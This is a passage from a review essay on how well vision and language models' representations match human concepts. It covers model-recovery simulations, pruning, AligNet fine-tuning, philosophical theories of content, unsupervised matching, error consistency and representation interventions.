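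The test images must be different from those used for fitting. Many layers have over 2,000 units, while fitting on two thirds of the THINGS objects uses only 1,236 images. With more units than images, some W can usually produce almost any pattern of similarities among those images, so a good fit to them means very little.

Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices with different amounts of freedom and tested them on held-out images.

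| Form of W | Numbers to fit for 1,024 units | Average accuracy | Worst and best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw similarities) | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9% to 53.7% |
| One weight per unit | 1,024 | 49.4% | 39.9% to 55.8% |
| Reduces each vector to 30 numbers | 30,720 | 55.7% | 51.2% to 59.4% |
| Full matrix | 1,048,576 | 55.5% | 50.7% to 59.6% |

Fitting raised average accuracy by about 12 percentage points and almost halved the gap between the worst and best models. With the full matrix, the most accurate models were a version of CLIP, at 59.6 per cent, and a classifier trained on labelled images, at 59.3 per cent. Before fitting, the classifier had been six points ahead. The full matrix did no better on average than the one with 30 outputs, so most of its million numbers did not improve prediction.

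### Whether the best-fitting model is the right one

When several fitted models score almost equally, a researcher needs to know whether the top-scoring model is the most like people. To examine this problem, Avitan and Golan used model recovery, in which they generated artificial choices from a known model and checked whether the standard analysis identified it.

The researchers first fitted each of the 20 models to 4.5 million human choices, using a full matrix W. They then set each model's temperature so that its most probable answer had an average probability of 67.8 per cent, the human ceiling, on the triplets that about 30 people had judged. This gave every model the same variability as people, so the artificial data were no less noisy than real data. Ordinary calibration would have made the less accurate models less confident.

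In each simulation, one fitted model stood in for the human population. Avitan and Golan drew new random triplets and sampled one answer to each from that model's probabilities. They then fitted all 20 models to these answers, starting each from its original vectors, including the model that had produced the answers. Recovery succeeded if the model that had produced the answers predicted the most answers on held-out images. They ran 600 simulations for each dataset size, and picking a model at random would have succeeded in 5 per cent of them.

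The true model came first in under 20 per cent of simulations with a few thousand triplets, and in fewer than half with 100,000. Even with 4.2 million triplets, nearly as many as in the whole THINGS dataset, it came first in under 80 per cent.

Real studies are harder than this case, where one of the candidates was exactly right and the analysis used the same kind of transformation that had produced the data. Testing on new images did not solve the problem, because it only exposes a W that works only on the training images, and two different models can each have a W that works on new images.

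Many of the errors were more serious than mistaking a model for a close relative. Avitan and Golan added ten models, most of them trained on images with text, and recovery levelled off at about 70 per cent. When they counted a simulation as a success if the winner had the same type of training as the true model (with labels, with images alone, or with images and text), the success rate was still only 73.7 per cent. The rate for telling apart the two main types of network design was 70.3 per cent, where guessing would be right about half the time. A fitted score is therefore weak evidence that, for example, learning from captions makes a model more human-like.

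### Why the wrong model wins

Some models were wrongly identified as the best match more often than others. CLIP ResNet-50 was the most frequent false winner, and it had also come first on the real human choices. Its lead there counts for less because it often led on choices that other models had made. Four of the 20 models ranked worse than second on average when predicting their own choices.

Differences in the number of units, and so in the size of W, did not cause the poor recovery. When Avitan and Golan reduced every model to 500 dimensions, recovery did not improve.

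How much fitting changed a model's geometry was more informative. The measure of change was 1 minus the correlation between the model's distances before and after fitting to human choices, using a version of correlation that accounts for pairs sharing items. The change was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50 but 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-V2, one of the models that the analysis often failed to recover. The distances of two different models typically correlated at 0.2 to 0.5 before fitting, and fitting to the same human choices made them far more alike.

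In a regression across all pairs of models, those that had shifted more tended to be worse at predicting other models' choices, and their own choices were harder to trace back to them. This is probably because every source model had been through the same fit, so all the artificial choices resembled human ones. A model that starts far from people has to relearn a large correction from noisy choices, while the penalty discourages large corrections. CLIP ResNet-50 started close and had less to relearn.

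Models were also harder to recover if their fitted representations had a high effective dimensionality. This is

(Σ vₖ)² / Σ vₖ²,

where vₖ is the variance along the k-th principal direction of the vectors. Two directions with variances of 5 and 5 give 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one line. After fitting, the value was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet B7, another model that often lost on its own data. The evidence for dimensionality is less secure than the evidence for shift. With another standard measure of dimensionality the effect was no longer significant, whereas the effect of shift remained. Both results rest on only 20 models.

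Restricting W makes recovery more accurate but makes the models worse at predicting human choices. A researcher who picks the analysis with the highest predictive accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that is poor at telling models apart. Avitan and Golan suggest using triplets on which the candidate models disagree, restricting W on psychological or biological grounds, or building models that need less correction.

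Their percentages apply to one task and one set of candidate models, and they expect worse results with larger sets. They also point out that in a real experiment the true model, whatever produces human judgements, is not among the candidates. An analysis that passes a recovery test could still rank the wrong model first in such an experiment.

A high fitted score supports the prediction claim. It also shows that a fairly simple transformation of the layer can recover much of the information behind people's choices. But W reflects the people's choices as well as the model, and we have no reason to suppose that the rest of the network weights the layer's features the way W does.

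### Removing units one category at a time

A more restricted fit gives each unit a weight of 1 or 0, keeping some units unchanged and deleting the others. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, used this method, called pruning, to test whether different categories depend on different parts of a model. They took VGG-19, an image classifier with 4,096 units in its second-to-last layer, and human similarity ratings for 120 images in each of several categories. For each category, they ranked the units by how much each contributed to the match with the human ratings, added them back in that order, and stopped where the match was best.

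| Category | Units kept | Variance in human ratings explained by all units | By the units kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 869 | 34% | 60% |
| Transport | 743 | 29% | 48% |
| Fruits | 626 | 8% | 19% |
| Furniture | 703 | 7% | 19% |
| Vegetables | 543 | 10% | 22% |

These gains are probably inflated, because the same images were used to choose the units and to score them. Bavaresco and colleagues' evidence that pruning generalises comes from earlier work, in which pruning raised the variance explained in new animal ratings from 61 to 75 per cent.

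Only one unit survived in all five categories, and roughly 1,500 survived in none. Bavaresco and colleagues conclude that the model has no common core of relevant units. However, random sets of the same sizes would give nearly the same result, with about 1,600 units in no set and either one or none in all five. The paper measures overlap as twice the number of shared units divided by the combined size of the two sets, and gives 0.04 to 0.1 as the level expected by chance. By that definition, the chance level for sets of these sizes is 0.14 to 0.20. Nine of the ten pairs of categories are close to the chance level, while fruits and vegetables overlap at 0.28, about twice that level.

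The low overlap could mean that people judge furniture and animals by unrelated features, or that the choice among many redundant units is partly arbitrary. A further analysis suggests that the features do differ. The team ran 50,000 other photographs through each set of units and compared the main direction in which the photographs varied. The photographs' positions along this direction correlated at 0.90 between the fruit set and the vegetable set, but at only 0.14 between the fruit set and the transport set. The furniture units responded most strongly to man-made objects with straight lines, and the fruit units to fruit.

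In a second experiment, the team divided each category's pairs into more and less similar ones, split both groups at random, and pruned the model separately on each of the four parts. Comparing two random parts of the same kind shows how much the selection of units varies by chance, which is the missing benchmark. The team reports that judging similar pairs drew on different units from judging dissimilar ones, though transport was an exception when they compared which units survived. If that is right, no single set of weights will match human similarity judgements everywhere, much as Nosofsky's account of context would predict.

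### Retraining the model on human judgements

Pruning and linear probing leave the network's own weights unchanged. Other researchers change those weights so that the network itself produces more human-like similarities. *Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning* does this with odd-one-out judgements of social videos. It argues that training on these judgements constrains the model's internal geometry, whereas rewarding good output need not. The moral-judgement study by Li, Teng and colleagues found the same contrast.

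The largest such effort, in still images, is *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (*Nature*, 2025). The 4.7 million THINGS choices cover only 1,854 photographs, so the team used the choices to adjust one model, the teacher, which then labelled a much larger set of images for other models, the students.

The method, called AligNet, used a large version of SigLIP as the teacher. The team fitted a matrix to the teacher's vectors, much as in linear probing, but used estimated probabilities for all three options instead of each person's single choice, so that the teacher would also reflect how divided people were. Its accuracy on THINGS rose from 44.2 to 61.7 per cent. The team then clustered about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs by the teacher's similarities and drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. Finally,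 they adjusted all the weights of each student to bring its probabilities for these triplets close to the teacher's, with a penalty for moving far from its original weights.

To test the student models, the team collected a new set of odd-one-out judgements, called Levels, from 473 participants. Coarse triplets show images from three different categories, fine triplets show three images from one category, and class-boundary triplets show two images from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet. The team balanced the categories so that dogs and birds, which are very common in ImageNet, would not dominate.

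The gains were largest on the coarse triplets. The table gives the share of triplets on which the model agreed with most people. In the control, the student models copied a teacher that had not been fitted to human choices.

| Student and its original training | Original | Linear fit only | Control | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (labelled images) | 36.1% | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.7% |
| CapPa (writing captions) | 43.0% | 66.7% | 53.6% | 66.1% |
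| DINOv2 (images alone) | 57.4% | 66.1% | 49.4% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B (images with text) | 46.9% | 68.2% | 51.7% | 68.5% |

For CapPa and SigLIP, a linear fit to THINGS did about as well on these new images as retraining the whole network, which is good evidence that they already had suitable features in the wrong proportions. ViT-B apparently lacked such features, since a linear fit helped it little. Nearly two thirds of its AligNet gain also appeared in the control, so most of that improvement came from copying a better model rather than from human judgements. For DINOv2, the control lowered the score, so the human choices account for the whole gain.

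On fine triplets, AligNet scored at most seven points above the control, and the score of DINOv1, an earlier relative of DINOv2, stayed at 62.9 per cent. The linear fit lowered the scores of five of the seven students, so a matrix fitted to random THINGS triplets can evidently distort finer distinctions.

All the AligNet students exceeded the human agreement of 61.9 per cent on coarse triplets, which is possible when models are scored on agreement with the majority.

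### Gains on tasks outside the fit

Improvement on a task not used in the fitting is better evidence than the fit itself, especially if the task is very different. Levels uses the same question as THINGS, and its photographs come from ImageNet, which also supplied the training triplets. Its class-boundary triplets have the same two-and-one structure as the training triplets. Other datasets differ more from those used in the fitting. In an existing study where people arranged pictures on a screen, ViT-B's correlation with the human similarities rose from 0.06 to 0.75, compared with 0.44 for the control. With ratings of images within single categories, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.45, but the control reached 0.42, so the human choices added almost nothing.

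People took longer over some triplets than others, and a model's uncertainty should be higher on those triplets if the same comparisons are close for the model. For coarse triplets, the correlation between model uncertainty and human response times was at most 0.18 in the original models and about 0.5 after AligNet. The training used no response times, but the teacher's probabilities did reflect disagreement between people, which tends to accompany slow answers.

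The students also became better at ordinary recognition. When they classified images from one labelled example per class, accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. On photographs chosen because models usually misclassify them, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. These tasks require a model to recognise new cases, but a student could also gain accuracy by copying a stronger teacher.

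In MPI CBS's press release *When AI “thinks” like us* (2025), Andrew Lampinen says the method teaches models about "the hierarchical structure of human conceptual knowledge". The distances support part of this. After training, images of animals moved closer together and further from plants, even where a lizard had previously been close to a leaf of similar texture. But because this result concerns what training can put into a network, it cannot show that the original networks shared human concepts. The student networks also ended up so alike that their final scores give little indication of which had been closest to people at the start.

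The most direct test of what human choices contribute compared an AligNet model with one trained without them, using cases where the two models disagreed. Every participant agreed with the AligNet model more often than with the other.

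## What sharing a concept requires, and which tests bear on it

It is easier for a model to predict people's choices than to share their concepts. How much easier depends on what determines a representation's content, or what it is about. Philosophers have argued over this since the late 1980s, partly with neural networks in mind. Depending on the theory, a high correlation is strong evidence of shared concepts or almost none.

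### Content as position in a space

Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that a brain represents an object as a pattern of activity over its neurons. This pattern is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron, and comparing two people's representations of a dog means comparing the positions of their two points. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore replied that this comparison works only if the two spaces are identical. No two brains have the same number of neurons or the same connections, and no two people have had the same experiences, so on this theory no two people would mean the same thing by "dog".

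*Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks* (Kieval, 2022) traces RSA back to experiments by Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell, who found a way to compare spaces with different numbers of dimensions. They trained small networks to classify colours, varying the colour encoding and the number of units in the middle layer. The number of distances between pairs of colours is the same however many units a network has, so they listed each network's distances in the same order and correlated the lists. The correlations were high. Their method is almost exactly RSA, and the 2008 paper that introduced RSA cites their work.

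Churchland thought this settled the matter, since in his view two people's concepts need only be similar, not identical, and the similarity could now be measured. Fodor and Lepore replied that a measure did not answer their objection, which was that distances do not determine meaning. They argued that the dimensions of the space must stand for something before a position in it can stand for anything.

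*Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* gives two examples of the problem. In the first, one person's space has a dimension for loyalty and another's does not. The similarity between their concepts of a dog depends on how much loyalty matters to the concept, and we can't determine that from the distances. In the second, one person represents a dog as small in size and medium in speed, while another represents it as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The dog has the same position in both spaces, but the two people represent it differently.

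If the dog is at (1, 2), and we add a cow at (3, 1) and a tortoise at (1, 0), the dog is 2.24 from the cow and 2 from the tortoise, and the cow is 2.24 from the tortoise. These distances are the same whether the coordinates are rough scores for size and speed or for usefulness and furriness, so the two dissimilarity matrices used in RSA are identical.

The distances in the two spaces are less likely to keep matching as more items are added. A silkworm is tiny and slow, so it is near (0, 0) in the space of size and speed. But it is very useful and not at all furry, so it is near (3, 0) in the space of usefulness and furriness. A defender of Churchland can argue that over thousands of varied items, only systems with the same dimensions would have the same distances. This is a reasonable assumption for most natural features, but it depends on how features happen to go together in the world,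 while Fodor and Lepore's objection was about what meaning is.

They also objected that Churchland's view makes content holistic. If the content of each point depends on its position relative to every other point, then one cannot compare two people's concepts of a dog without comparing everything else they represent. Kieval describes an alternative that avoids this by identifying a concept with a region of the space instead of a pattern of distances. If the same pictures produce a cluster in each of two networks, the clusters can represent the same property even if the rest of the spaces differ.

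On Churchland's view, a high correlation over a rich range of items would constitute similarity between concepts, leaving only worries about noise and the choice of items. Fodor and Lepore's view implies that the correlation would show nothing about shared content until someone established what the dimensions stand for.

But their demand for identical content may exclude most pairs of people, as well as models, if concepts vary as much as Marti and colleagues found.

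### Content from causes and from inferences

Fodor, Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan developed theories on which a representation's content depends on its causal relation to the world. Roughly, an internal state represents dogs if it reliably responds to dogs and has the function of doing so. Its distances to other states are at most evidence of its content. The networks that relied on a planted white patch matched the geometry of representations in monkeys' brains, but on a causal theory they represented the position of the patch, because they responded to it. A correlation shows that two systems respond to properties that differ across stimuli in similar ways, but researchers have to vary the properties separately to find out which ones each system responds to.

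Language models are a harder case because text is their only contact with most things. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that taps a cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages, without seeing anything the islanders write about. They denied that it would understand the messages. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that the similar structure of spaces learned separately from text, pictures and sound undermines this example. On a causal theory, that similarity would matter only if it showed that the word "dog" in a text is connected to dogs in the right way, through the people who saw dogs and wrote about them. It is disputed whether such an indirect connection is enough.

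Causal theories have difficulty explaining concepts of things that do not exist. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* points out that "dragon" lies near the words for serpent and monster in both English and Portuguese, although no dragon ever caused anyone to use the word. The paper uses this example against the idea that shared geometry mirrors the fundamental structure of reality, but it is equally a problem for a simple causal account of the concept.

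Other philosophers, such as Robert Brandom, hold that a concept's content depends on its use in inference. Someone who has the concept of a dog will conclude that a dog is an animal, that it needs food and that it is not a cat. A correlation bears on this only indirectly. Similarity guides some inferences. For example, people who are told that dogs have a certain enzyme would be more likely to expect it in wolves than in spoons. But a dissimilarity matrix is symmetric, so it cannot represent an inference that holds in only one direction, such as the inference from being a dog to being an animal. A toy dog can also be very close to a real dog in a picture-based space, although nobody would infer that the toy needs food.

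On this view, a researcher would have to test the inferences themselves, including ones that similarity does not predict.

### Whether a shared geometry shows a shared mechanism

Even setting content aside, a high RSA score may not show that two systems recognise objects by the same mechanism. The score depends on a measure of distance, which researchers choose without knowing which differences in response the rest of the system uses. Correlation distance ignores how strongly a group of neurons responds overall, whereas straight-line distance includes it. If later stages of the brain use overall strength to tell animals from objects, correlation distance leaves out information the brain relies on. If they do not use it, straight-line distance counts differences that play no part in recognition.

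The choice of distance measure can change a scientific conclusion. In 2014, Ramírez and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at faces turned to five angles. The researchers wanted to know whether each neuron in a face-responsive area prefers a single view or responds alike to mirror-image views, such as faces turned 45 degrees to the left and right. The data favoured single views when analysed with correlation distance, but the two hypotheses fitted equally well with straight-line distance.

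Confounds are also a problem. Some image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape, yet networks of the same types have representations whose geometry resembles that of activity in the human visual cortex.

Kieval gives a more favourable account, on which RSA explains by idealising. A scientist who assumes a frictionless plane knows that none exists, but the assumption brings out a pattern that real planes follow approximately. Kieval compares this to watching a chess program. One could in principle predict the screen's next state from every pixel, but it is far easier, though slightly less accurate, to describe the pixels as knights and rooks and predict the next move. RSA likewise ignores most of what neurons and units do, and tests whether a brain and a network follow the same large-scale pattern. If they do, researchers can experiment on the network to form hypotheses about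 the brain.

Kieval's main example is a 2014 comparison of 37 computer models with brain data from people and monkeys. A network trained only to recognise objects was better than models designed to imitate the visual system at predicting how the brain groups categories. Kieval suggests that systems that must solve the same task will tend to arrive at the same pattern.

This is a fair defence of RSA as a source of hypotheses. It gives weaker support to the claim that the network and the brain have the same mechanism, because the shared pattern may be no more specific than a separation of animals from objects, which many mechanisms could produce. It also doesn't establish that they share concepts. Kieval says that the approach remains useful even when the evidence leaves open what a representation is about, and so can partly sidestep doubts about content.

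### Matching items without labels

Ordinary RSA uses a known correspondence between the rows of the human distance matrix and the rows of the model's. A stricter test withholds this information. An algorithm must match the items in two unlabelled matrices using only the distances, finding, for example, that item 412 in one is item 87 in the other.

Gromov-Wasserstein alignment does this by looking for the matching that best preserves distances. It minimises

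Σ (Hᵢⱼ − Mₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ,

where Hᵢⱼ is the human distance between items i and j, Mₖₗ is the model's distance between items k and l, and Tᵢₖ is how strongly the method matches human item i to model item k. The sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l. If i goes with k and j goes with l, the distance from i to j should be close to the distance from k to l. The researcher reveals the labels at the end and counts the correct matches.

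A model that only separates animals from vehicles clearly fails this test, even if it correlates strongly with human judgements. It places every animal at the same distance from every other animal. With 50 animals and 50 vehicles, shuffling the animals or swapping all of them with all the vehicles therefore doesn't worsen the fit. If the method picks at random among these equally good matchings, it matches one item in 100 correctly on average, the same as guessing.

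*Investigating fine- and coarse-grained structural correspondences* (Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to human similarities among the 1,854 THINGS objects and to several types of vision model. A random matching would get one object right on average. CLIP models, which learn from pictures with text, consistently matched people well on both individual objects and broad categories. Models trained on unlabelled pictures matched people only to a limited degree, although their representations of the objects still formed clusters that reflected people's broad categories.

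This is better evidence of a detailed match than a correlation would be. The ranking also differs from the one based on odd-one-out choices, where the raw similarities from one large version of CLIP predicted fewer choices than AlexNet's did. Takahashi and colleagues connect the result to the role of language in learning precise representations. That is plausible, but CLIP models also tend to learn from more varied pictures than other models do, so the text may not be the only cause.

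Matching without labels can also work between two artificial systems. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes an experiment by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched vision models to language models without any paired examples. The resulting classifier assigned 51.1 per cent of pictures to the correct category out of ten, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The paper also cites work by Roads and Love, who found that such matching becomes easier as the number of concepts grows. This gives some support to Churchland's conjecture that a rich enough set of distances leaves few alternative ways to match the concepts.

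But in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) found that methods without paired examples failed to match individual items in real model representations. Supplying pairs for as little as 1 per cent of the data fixed this. These methods compared the overall distribution of the vectors instead of the distances between items, so the failure does not contradict Takahashi and colleagues. But it means that two spaces can look alike as a whole even when their individual items do not correspond.

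Unsupervised matching supports a strong form of the geometry claim. It cannot establish the concept claim, because a spreadsheet of the human distances would pass perfectly but could not recognise a new dog. A network could also pass partly because of features of the photographs, since people judged only one picture of each object.

### Comparing dimensions one at a time

Fodor and Lepore wanted to know what the dimensions stand for. Researchers can try to find out by extracting dimensions from a model and from people with the same method, then comparing the two lists.

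In a 2025 study summarised in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements of the THINGS objects from people and two AI models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They used SPoSE to derive a 66-dimensional embedding for people and for each model. Many of the models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as "animal-related" or a fine-grained pattern. The models' embeddings aligned strongly with the human one, and they also aligned with activity in brain regions that respond to faces and to places. Both models are several generations old, so the remaining differences from people may not hold for current models.

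Another 2025 study, by Florian Mahner and colleagues, used a similar approach on an image classifier. The classifier's dimensions also looked interpretable, but they mostly reflected visual properties, while people's had more to do with meaning. Comparing dimensions can show where two systems differ, which a single correlation cannot.

This test describes the geometry in more detail and suggests what may explain it. It is doubtful that it answers Fodor and Lepore, because people name each dimension by looking at the objects that score highest on it. A dimension on which dogs, horses and fish all score highly could represent being an animal, or being something that people write about feeding. A language model could learn the second from text alone, and the list of objects would look the same.

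SPoSE also affects the result, because it forces every embedding to be sparse and non-negative, which favours dimensions that look like categories in both people and models. A set of 35 dimensions describes the human choices about as well as a set of 66, so a model may match one set better than the other. It is therefore safer to say that a model has a dimension that orders objects the way a human dimension does than to say that it has the same feature.

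### Equal prediction with different organisation

Two sets of representations can predict the same data equally well and still be organised differently. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) showed this in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, using brain recordings from a storyteller and 22 listeners.

The stories, told in Mandarin, contained 766 different nouns and verbs. Twenty people rated each word on ten dimensions, such as space, emotion, animacy (how much the word relates to living things) and socialness. Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words with the same instructions. Hong and colleagues used the ratings to estimate the part of the storyteller's brain activity that varied with each dimension, then tested how well this part predicted the listeners' brain activity. They controlled for the sound of the speech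 and used random ratings with the same word timing as a baseline.

All six sets of ratings predicted the listeners' activity better than random ratings did, with no significant difference among them (p = 0.28). All six also predicted how well individual listeners had understood the stories, again without a clear difference. These results do not by themselves establish that the models' ratings were interchangeable with people's.

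The predictions were organised differently. For each set of ratings, Hong and colleagues compared the ten dimensions according to which pairs of storyteller and listener brain regions each dimension linked. The models differed from people most on animacy. Emotion overlapped least with the human results, and this overlap did not improve in the more capable models, although the overall match did. A classifier using both the location and timing of the effects could also tell the human-based results from those of each model when tested on new listeners.

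Hong and colleagues suggest that animacy, emotion and socialness depend on bodily and social experience, which text only partly conveys. The result fits this explanation, but it also fits others. They compared the models with the average ratings of one group of 20 people, and a second group's average would also have differed somewhat from the first. Without knowing how much two such groups differ, it is hard to say how much of the gap is between models and people in general. They also studied the models' written ratings rather than their internal activations.

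The result supports the prediction claim, since the models' ratings were about as useful as people's. It also shows how a system could pass a test of prediction without sharing the human organisation. Because the ten dimensions overlap, ratings on the other nine can compensate for wrong ratings on emotion and give the same total.

### Making the same mistakes

Two people who have the same concept of a bear will probably find the same pictures of bears hard to recognise. Two systems that recognise bears by different features will tend to fail on different pictures, even if they fail equally often. Error consistency measures whether two systems fail on the same pictures.

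Suppose a person and a model each recognise 80 of 100 pictures. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68 by chance. If they in fact have 12 errors in common, they are both right on 72 and agree on 84. The score is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which here is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.50. A κ of 0 means that the errors coincide no more than chance would produce, and 1 means that the two fail on exactly the same pictures.

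*More Accurate, Less Human* applied this measure to 45 models and 80 silhouettes, which were solid black shapes with no texture or inner detail. The models and ten people chose among 16 labels, such as bear, bottle and truck. On average, the people were right 71.9 per cent of the time, and κ between two of them was 0.489.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Only four of those 34 reached the human level of error consistency, and the other 30 had a median score of 78 per cent of that level. SigLIP, for example, was more accurate than people but shared few of their errors, whereas CLIP had roughly human accuracy and nearly human error consistency.

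The four models that did well on both counts were closed commercial systems, with κ between 0.54 and 0.59. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Agreement between individuals varied from 0.15 to 0.81, and the most typical person scored 0.616 against the whole group, so these values do not show that the models are more human-like than people are. With only 80 pictures, the ranking of models with similar scores is also uncertain.

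Error consistency bears more directly than RSA on whether concepts are shared, because it involves recognising new examples of a kind, but it can still overstate or understate what is shared. The measure records only whether each answer was right, so it counts as agreement if people mistake a bear for a dog and the model mistakes it for a truck. Some outlines are also ambiguous for almost any system that uses shape, so a program that compared outlines with stored templates might share many human errors without knowing anything else about bears.

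Conversely, a model that recognised every silhouette would have a κ of 0, because it would have no errors to share, but this would not be good evidence that it lacked the concept of a bear. *More Accurate, Less Human* treats agreement as evidence about behaviour and says that it does not imply a human-like mechanism.

Error consistency could also help researchers choose a distance measure for RSA. If networks that are similar by one measure also make similar errors, but networks that are similar by another measure do not, that is some reason to think the first measure reflects what the networks use.

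### Items on which the hypotheses disagree

Most randomly chosen items cannot distinguish one explanation from another. Suppose a model groups objects by appearance while people group them by what they are for, and the two principles give the same answer on 90 of 100 triplets. The model will agree with people 90 per cent of the time, and only the other ten triplets can show that it uses a different principle. Choosing items on which the principles conflict is more efficient.

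In a 2018 study that Kieval describes, Martin and colleagues used objects like a hairdryer, which looks like a gun but belongs with a hairbrush. They made one dissimilarity matrix from people's judgements of how the objects looked and another from judgements of what people knew about them. The two matrices were not significantly correlated, so matching one would not help a system match the other.

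The team then compared both matrices with word2vec and with scans of the participants' brains. The word2vec similarities correlated with the matrix for knowledge. Activity in the perirhinal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, reflected both appearance and knowledge, whichever one the participants were judging.

Because the matrices were unrelated, the word2vec result cannot be a by-product of how the objects look. This supports a more specific geometry claim, about which similarities the model captures, but it rules out only appearance, the alternative the researchers thought of. "Hairdryer" and "hairbrush" often occur in the same texts, so word2vec could group them without any information about what a hairdryer does. Adding a leaf blower to the test would help separate these explanations, since it also blows air but is seldom mentioned in the same sentence as a hairdryer.

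Researchers can also use items on which the candidate models disagree, as Avitan and Golan recommend and the AligNet team did. This is a good way to find out which of two models is closer to people, but it can miss errors the models share because it leaves out triplets on which they agree.

### Changing the representation

None of these tests shows whether a model uses the representation. A researcher can find out by changing the representation while the model runs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in the way expected from the concept.

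Most people asked to pick the odd one out of a dog, a van and a bus would pick the dog. Suppose a direction in a model's representation space separates animals from vehicles. If that direction carries the model's concept of an animal, then moving the van's representation far enough towards the animal side should make the model group the van with the dog and pick the bus instead. The model should also answer that the van needs food, while its answers about the van's colour stay the same. A shift of the same size in a random direction should cause neither change.

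Some existing experiments cover parts of this design. Lampinen and colleagues shifted small networks' activations along the direction for one fact, which changed only the networks' answers about that fact. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* altered moral representations in language models and measured the effect on their moral judgements, which comes closer to a test of a human concept.

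In the moral training study by Li, Teng and colleagues, training produced more human-like similarities but improved the answers only slightly. A match in geometry therefore does not necessarily have much effect on the answers. Either the answers did not depend much on those similarities, or the training did not change the parts of the representation that the answers depended on.

Dhimoila and colleagues built a benchmark for comparing concepts across models that includes interventions of this type. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. They distinguished two properties that researchers often conflate: translation, which means that the features can be used to convert one model's representation of an item into the other's, and concept consistency, which means that the individual features match one to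 one. Training for either property did not reliably produce the other, so being able to convert one model's representations into another's is not evidence that both contain the same concepts.

They also checked the benchmark against human judgement. Participants saw the pictures that most strongly activated a feature in one model, then picked which of two other sets of pictures belonged to the matching feature in another model. The odds of a correct answer were 1.50 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features with poor ones, and 2.75 times as high as for features from models trained without any alignment. If people had been right half the time without alignment, for example, odds 2.75 times as high would mean being right 73 per cent of the time. People could therefore see what the score measures, but the test compared the features of two models with each other, not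 with any person's own concepts.

A successful intervention supports the claim that the model uses a feature, which a correlation cannot establish. A system without the concept could still pass a narrow version of the test. The direction might represent fur, which would be enough to group the van with the dog, or it might simply make the word "animal" more likely in the output. Testing many different inferences and repeating the intervention with hairless animals and fur coats would each make these explanations less plausible. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because a model may store the same information in several places and use another copy.

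Researchers cannot move an object along one dimension in a person's mind, but they can change what people believe about the object, for instance by telling them that the dog in the picture is a robot. If people then group the dog with the van, and a model makes the same switch when researchers move its representation of the dog towards machines, the people and the model agree about what follows from being an animal as well as about which things look alike.
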